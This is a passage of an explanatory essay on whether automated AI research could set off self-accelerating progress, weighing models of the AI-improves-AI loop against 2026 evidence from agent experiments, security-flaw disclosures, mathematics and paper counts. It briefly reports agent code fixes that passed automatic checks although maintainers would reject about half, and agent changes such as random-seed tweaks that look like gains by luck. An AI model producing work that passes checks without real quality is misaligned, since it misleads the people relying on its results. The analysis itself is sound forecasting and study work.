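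Suppose the automated researchers also do 5 percent of the research on chips. Doubling their number raises total effort on chips by only about 3.5 percent. But with a β of 0.2, the return to chip research is about 5, so this raises chip performance by about a quarter of a doubling. Better chips can run more automated researchers, so each doubling in the number of researchers now leads to 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 further doublings. Each round is therefore larger than the last, and growth accelerates.

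Vinding's claim that progress depends on many tools improving together does not defeat this argument, because here the tools do improve together. Falling research productivity stops growth from accelerating in software alone but not in the two fields combined.

### Adding bottlenecks to the six-year result

The example assumes that each doubling of automated researchers adds another 3.5 percent to chip research, without limit, even though they can do only 5 percent of the tasks. If the other 95 percent are essential, Benjamin Jones's rule implies that perfecting tasks that account for 5 percent of spending would make research at most 11 percent faster, however many automated researchers there are. Chip research would get that boost once, and then growth would fade again.

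Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The automated share of research would have to keep rising well beyond the initial 5 percent, which is not enough to cause the explosion by itself. Such a rise is plausible if general-purpose AI keeps improving, and digital people would meet the condition for every cognitive task at once.

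History also gives some reason to doubt that modest automation is enough. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. They took over roughly 70 percent of the work people still did in 1950, yet growth did not accelerate. Vinding made the same observation without the numbers. The comparison is loose, because the estimates come from ChatGPT and most of those machines couldn't help invent their successors. Still, anyone who thinks automating software research and 5 percent of other work would start explosive growth needs to explain why AI is so different from earlier machines. The best answer is probably that automated researchers can multiply and improve much faster than tractors or typewriters could.

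Trammell's cap is harder to overcome, because both kinds of feedback work by increasing research effort. He writes that no model economists or AI forecasters have used includes parallelization technology. If chip engineers need months to manufacture and test each new design, they may not be able to use the extra effort that software research makes available. The 0.25 in the example would then shrink, and the acceleration would stop if it fell below 0.2.

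Reinvested output eases some bottlenecks but not others. A richer economy can ease the shortage of instruments by buying more microscopes and building more test factories. It can also pay for a thousand clinical trials at once, but a trial that measures how patients are doing after five years still takes five years.

The six-year figure therefore seems optimistic if most research outside software still depends on human labor and slow experiments. Growth could still explode over a longer period, and the timing would depend on how quickly automation spreads and laboratories learn to use more researchers.

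Trammell proposes a way to start measuring the second of these. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools can raise that size. The experiment would have to separate crowding from the problem getting harder as the agents make progress, since both make extra agents look less useful. The results would also apply only to software, where an experiment can take minutes. Laboratories that have to wait for cells to grow might reach their limit with far fewer researchers.

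## What automated AI research shows so far

If automated research can speed up progress in any field, it should do so first in AI research. This is the first field in which automated researchers could use their own discoveries to increase their numbers. If they find a way to run their own software on half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them, whereas a chemist who finds a better catalyst is still one chemist. Most AI experiments also need only computers, and some take just minutes.

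### Once around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop with three steps. Research improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more research. The acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed.

Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train an AI system to a given level. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. One point is a small step, equal to the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, both models from the AI company Anthropic.

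Suppose research effort doubles:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. A doubling of effort eventually doubles efficiency.
2. Doubling efficiency raises capability by about 4.5 points.
3. More capable AI raises research effort again.

If the third step at least doubles research effort, each round is at least as large as the last. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each point of capability to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, but they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent.

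At 9 percent, the original doubling of research effort leads to a further increase of about 48 percent, and the next two rounds add about 25 and 13 percent. All the rounds of the loop together turn the doubling into a nearly fivefold increase, but research effort then stops growing unless someone adds more people or chips.

### How firm are the 15 and the 9 percent?

The 9 percent comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. When Anthropic released its first coding agent in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain. Its models have since improved by 16 points, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded.

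Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain. In another survey, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster engineers don't add to it, so research output should increase less than the engineers' own work does.

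But the gain per point could have risen steeply over the 16 points, which an average would not show. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 1 percent, each of the last eight would have had to raise it by about 18 percent to give a fourfold gain. The loop would then already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising. They note that the share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026.

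The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of that growth rate, some of which cover only part of the training process. The table shows the threshold under four of these estimates if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
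|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, a gain of 9 percent per point is already enough for AI research to accelerate by itself. Whether it is doing so therefore depends as much on how fast algorithms improve as on how much AI helps researchers, and AI companies publish little about either.

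### If AI did all the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic about the strength of the loop. They ask whether software progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if AI systems could replace every researcher at an AI company. They consider such acceleration "at least decently likely" but say that nobody can be confident either way.

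They start from estimates of the return to research in several kinds of software, most of them from the work of Erdil and colleagues:

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing the median improvement in algorithms, 28 percent a year, by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 percent a year. Eth and Davidson then allow for improvements that these studies leave out, such as better ways to use a model after training, and estimate a return between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for their experiments,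 which the AI systems in their scenario would lack.

The pace of software improvement after full automation depends heavily on the return. If the first doubling of software takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days with a return of 3, or 41, 55, 74 and 100 days with a return of 0.7. Even in the slower case, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson compare to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware together.

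Their view differs from that of Cunningham and colleagues mainly because they consider a later stage. AI that helps people may improve a great deal without doubling what those people achieve. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency doubles research effort, so only the return to research matters. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that this return is about 1, full automation would put the loop almost exactly at the threshold. The two papers can both be right, because the loop may be too weak today but become strong enough once AI no longer needs human researchers.

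### Fixed chips and slow training

The most serious problem for Eth and Davidson's argument is that twice as many researchers would have to share the same number of chips. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider a model in which computing power for experiments accounts for about two thirds of research effort. Doubling the number of researchers then raises total effort by only 26 percent, which cuts the effective return to about a third of its previous value, well below 1.

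Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. But Eth and Davidson concede that researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale of computing, and these would run out if the scale stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved much more for large training runs than for small ones.

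Training also takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that growth models often omit how long each round of AI improving AI takes. If every generation takes six months, only ten fit in five years, so capability stays finite however much each generation improves on the last. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time per generation shrinks toward zero.

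Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers could use part of each improvement to speed up training. If the first training run took two months and each later run took 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Training time would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it, as long as researchers could keep shortening the runs. Ord's argument is also a bigger problem for forecasts of a singularity than for Karnofsky's forecast. Growth can accelerate without limit and never become infinite, for example if the growth rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of capability.

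Tadepalli (2026) tries to cover the stages before and after full automation in one model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects to treating many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one, arguing that no number of first-year students would have done the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, AI has to learn more kinds of research task, or people will hold up progress at the tasks it can't do. At the same time, it has to do more work with each chip on the tasks it already knows, because the same chips have to cover each task it adds.

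Tadepalli estimates the returns to two kinds of improvement, learning new tasks and becoming more efficient. Both returns have to be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. He estimates a return of about 3.5 for learning new tasks, based on how quickly AI has progressed to tasks that take people longer. For efficiency, he estimates 1.07, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of his simulations. That share rises from zero when efficiency improves slowly to 85 percent when it improves fast.

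His central estimate for efficiency is close to the return of about 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use, so it leaves almost no room for further obstacles. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. If computing power is as much of a bottleneck as Ho and Whitfill think, 49 percent is much too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

### Apples within reach

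Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, base a model of AI research on the idea that what counts as "low-hanging" depends on who is looking. In the model, each apple on a tree is a possible improvement to an algorithm. People can reach the whole tree but find apples slowly. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, search faster and more cheaply but can't reach above a certain height.

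Let h be the share of apples that agents can reach. If H and G stand for how thoroughly humans and agents have searched, then:

apples left = h × e^(−H−G) + (1 − h) × e^(−H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both are picking, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 60 percent of the apples on a tree, and people have already picked half of the apples at every height. The table shows the apples left as percentages of the original total.

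| | Within agents' reach | Above agents' reach | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone picks | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| After people have picked half | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| After agents have searched | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| After a better model, which reaches 80 percent, has searched | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The agents cut what remains from 50 to 20 percent, which would have taken people working alone about 1.3 times the effort they had already put in. The agents then stop making progress, and another million copies would find nothing more. Progress returns to the human pace until a better model arrives.

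It still makes sense to use agents first. If a dollar spent on agents buys a search for easier discoveries that is ten times as thorough as a dollar spent on people would buy, the formula implies that a company should let agents make about 93 percent of the discoveries within their reach before it goes back to paying people.

Cunningham and Shetty also consider what happens if the apples make the next robot taller, just as discoveries in AI research make the next AI more capable. The process keeps going if there are enough apples just above the robot's current reach. If there are too few, each generation gains less height than the last, and the process dies out.

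The model is deliberately simple. It has a fixed number of apples, whereas real discoveries often make new ones possible, and it leaves out people who use AI to help them pick. But it shows why the number of automated researchers can be a poor guide to progress. Today's automated researchers can be as numerous as digital people and still run out of discoveries they are able to make. Copies of a digital person would not stall at 60 percent, because a digital person would by definition reach as high as a human being.

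### Agents that train language models

In a small test of automated research in March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the code that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes, testing each with a training run of about five minutes on a single chip. Around 20 of the changes helped, and together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by about 11 percent.

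Karpathy had missed these improvements when he tuned the code by hand. According to Cunningham and Shetty, he called them real but not yet "novel, ground-breaking 'research'". Many were adjustments to settings, including changes to the random seed, the arbitrary number from which a training run starts. Changing the seed can look like an improvement by luck.

METR (2026) ran a harder test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. By early 2026, competitors had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds, so they had already found many of the improvements an agent might otherwise have found. METR had several AI models try to speed up the record-holding code in six large runs.

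To compare the agents with people, METR asked two leading competitors how long their improvements took. A gain of 1 percent took about 16 hours of work, which would cost about $2,500. METR then looked for the budget at which people would achieve as much as the agent. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

The crossing point came between zero and $3,000, although METR had spent more than $10,000. At $2,500 for each percent of speed-up, even $3,000 buys only about 1.2 percent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from 2025, found no improvements that held up when measured again. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR judged only about 70 percent of their changes good enough for the competition's organizer to accept.

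These results fit the apple-picking model well. Newer models got further, and with every model, additional spending soon bought less progress than the same money spent on people would have. But METR thinks its setup wasted computing power, and two interviews are weak evidence of what human progress costs. The agents also worked alone, and people using agents may do much better than either would alone.

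The best human ideas in the speedrun have cut the time far more than the agents' improvements have. A new training method called Muon cut it by 21 percent in 2024, and developers have since used Muon for models with a trillion adjustable numbers. Two of the AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe cut the time by about 1 percent each.

A large improvement to one part of a system can also have little effect on the whole. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, made an important calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which reduced total training time by 1 percent.

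### Discoveries in public records

If automated research were already speeding up discovery, public records should show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks for changes in how fast security flaws are found, mathematical problems are solved and algorithms are improved. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

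The clearest acceleration is in security flaws:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date given | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encrypts internet traffic) | 6 | 39 (August 5) | at least 46% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 1.3% |

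Many of the additional flaws are minor. In cURL, 22 of the 36 had the lowest severity rating. But the number with a higher rating rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly, though attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

AI may not explain the whole rise, since few of the flaws found in Firefox and Microsoft products are credited to it, and companies have been spending more on finding flaws. In cURL and OpenSSL, though, most of the additional flaws have some link to AI. Developers had missed these flaws, and AI-linked searches found them in months. This counts against Vinding's suggestion that most insights within reach may already have been found, at least for this kind of insight. If the apple-picking model is right, the rate of discovery should fall once current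 AI models have found what they can, but the data end too soon to tell.

METR thinks progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, though the acceleration is hard to measure. It checked five well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped to solve three of the problems in 2026, one of them only partly. The three include the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a polynomial function can be reversed. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to it. On a list of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green, just under two a year were solved from 2019 to 2025, at a steady rate. Three more have been solved since he last revised the list in December 2025, two of them with AI.

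The mathematician Paul Erdős left a much longer list of problems, and AI has solved many of them in 2026. But the number of solutions had already jumped in 2024, for reasons METR can't explain, and the dates are unreliable. The mathematician Terence Tao has said that AI had helped solve about fifty of the problems and that about six hundred remained. He thinks AI has been good at solving the easiest ones, and expects the next big advance in the models to make a few more solvable.

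METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms. Stockfish, the chess program, has improved at about the same rate since 2013. By August 2026, its developers had credited AI with only one change, which made the program 0.6 percent faster. METR calls the lack of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle", because AI has set records on several individual problems of this kind.

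This result is the most important of the three for the loop, because better algorithms would multiply the automated researchers. It may also be the least complete, because AI companies have good reason to keep their best algorithms secret. OpenAI, for instance, has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make its own text generation over 15 percent more efficient, a gain that would not appear in any of METR's records.

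Faster progress in AI does not by itself show that the loop is operating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and a single advance of that kind can speed up progress whether or not AI helped to make it.

### More code and more papers

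The largest numbers in this debate usually measure activity. Anthropic reported that its engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculates that under standard economic assumptions this implies researchers' productivity more than doubled, which is a substantial gain but far less than eightfold.

The gap arises partly because people write more code when it takes less effort, including code that was not worth writing before. Poor code quality also contributes. One standard programming test has AI agents fix problems in real software. In March 2026, METR reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the test's automatic checks.

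Mathematicians submitted 743 new papers in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, to the field's main online archive in July 2026, about twice the 2025 monthly average of 368. METR does not treat this as a doubling of discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) analyzed papers from the same archive and found that they don't seem to contain more results than before, whether measured by figures, tables or theorems. Theorems have not become less prone to error either. Output per author has risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers have more authors.

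Brand found that the number of papers is growing fastest in AI, and that the summaries of those papers have become more alike. More papers would still mean more results if each contained as many as before. But if researchers use AI mainly to write more papers about AI, the number of papers is a poor measure of how much they are learning.

### Fields that need experiments

In both mathematics and software, the successes came on problems where proposed answers are usually easy to check. Running a program shows whether it is faster, and a counterexample that takes great ingenuity to find may take little time to verify. METR notes that most problems with a clear numerical score are similarly easy to check, whereas physicists, chemists and biologists usually have to judge each other's work case by case.

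Karpathy's agent could be wrong about 97 percent of the time and still make progress because each test took only five minutes. If each test had required growing cells for a week, 700 tests in a row would have taken more than 13 years. A laboratory could run the tests side by side, but only with the equipment and staff for 700 cultures.

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs in the NanoGPT test, even though a training run takes less than two minutes. A more careful setup would have lowered this share.

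Automated researchers would be more useful to biologists if they could tell in advance which experiments were worth doing. There is some evidence that AI is getting better at this kind of judgment. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research, models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result may not carry over to biology, where researchers have far less data about which decisions turned out well.

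### From AI research to economic growth

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, and broad ones, which help them do everything else people pay for. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI requires only narrow capabilities. AI research could therefore accelerate, along with mathematics and software, while the rest of the economy changed slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across the whole economy.

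Automated research aimed only at raising test scores might also lead to AI that can learn a new job from a few examples, as people do. AI could then move into work for which there is little training data. Such a discovery could turn faster AI research into faster economic growth, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't show that it has happened.

So far AI's wider economic effects are small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent in total over the next three years.

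The loop between output and investment already operates in the AI industry. Better models bring in revenue and investors' money, which pay for more chips. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and so has the world's stock of AI chips. AI progress can therefore speed up without a self-sustaining loop in software, as long as the funding continues. Local opposition to data centers may slow this progress, since American developers canceled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

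Jones and Tonetti found that even unlimited productivity in software would add little to output. The whole economy could therefore grow explosively only if automated workers became useful far outside the fields where they now make discoveries.
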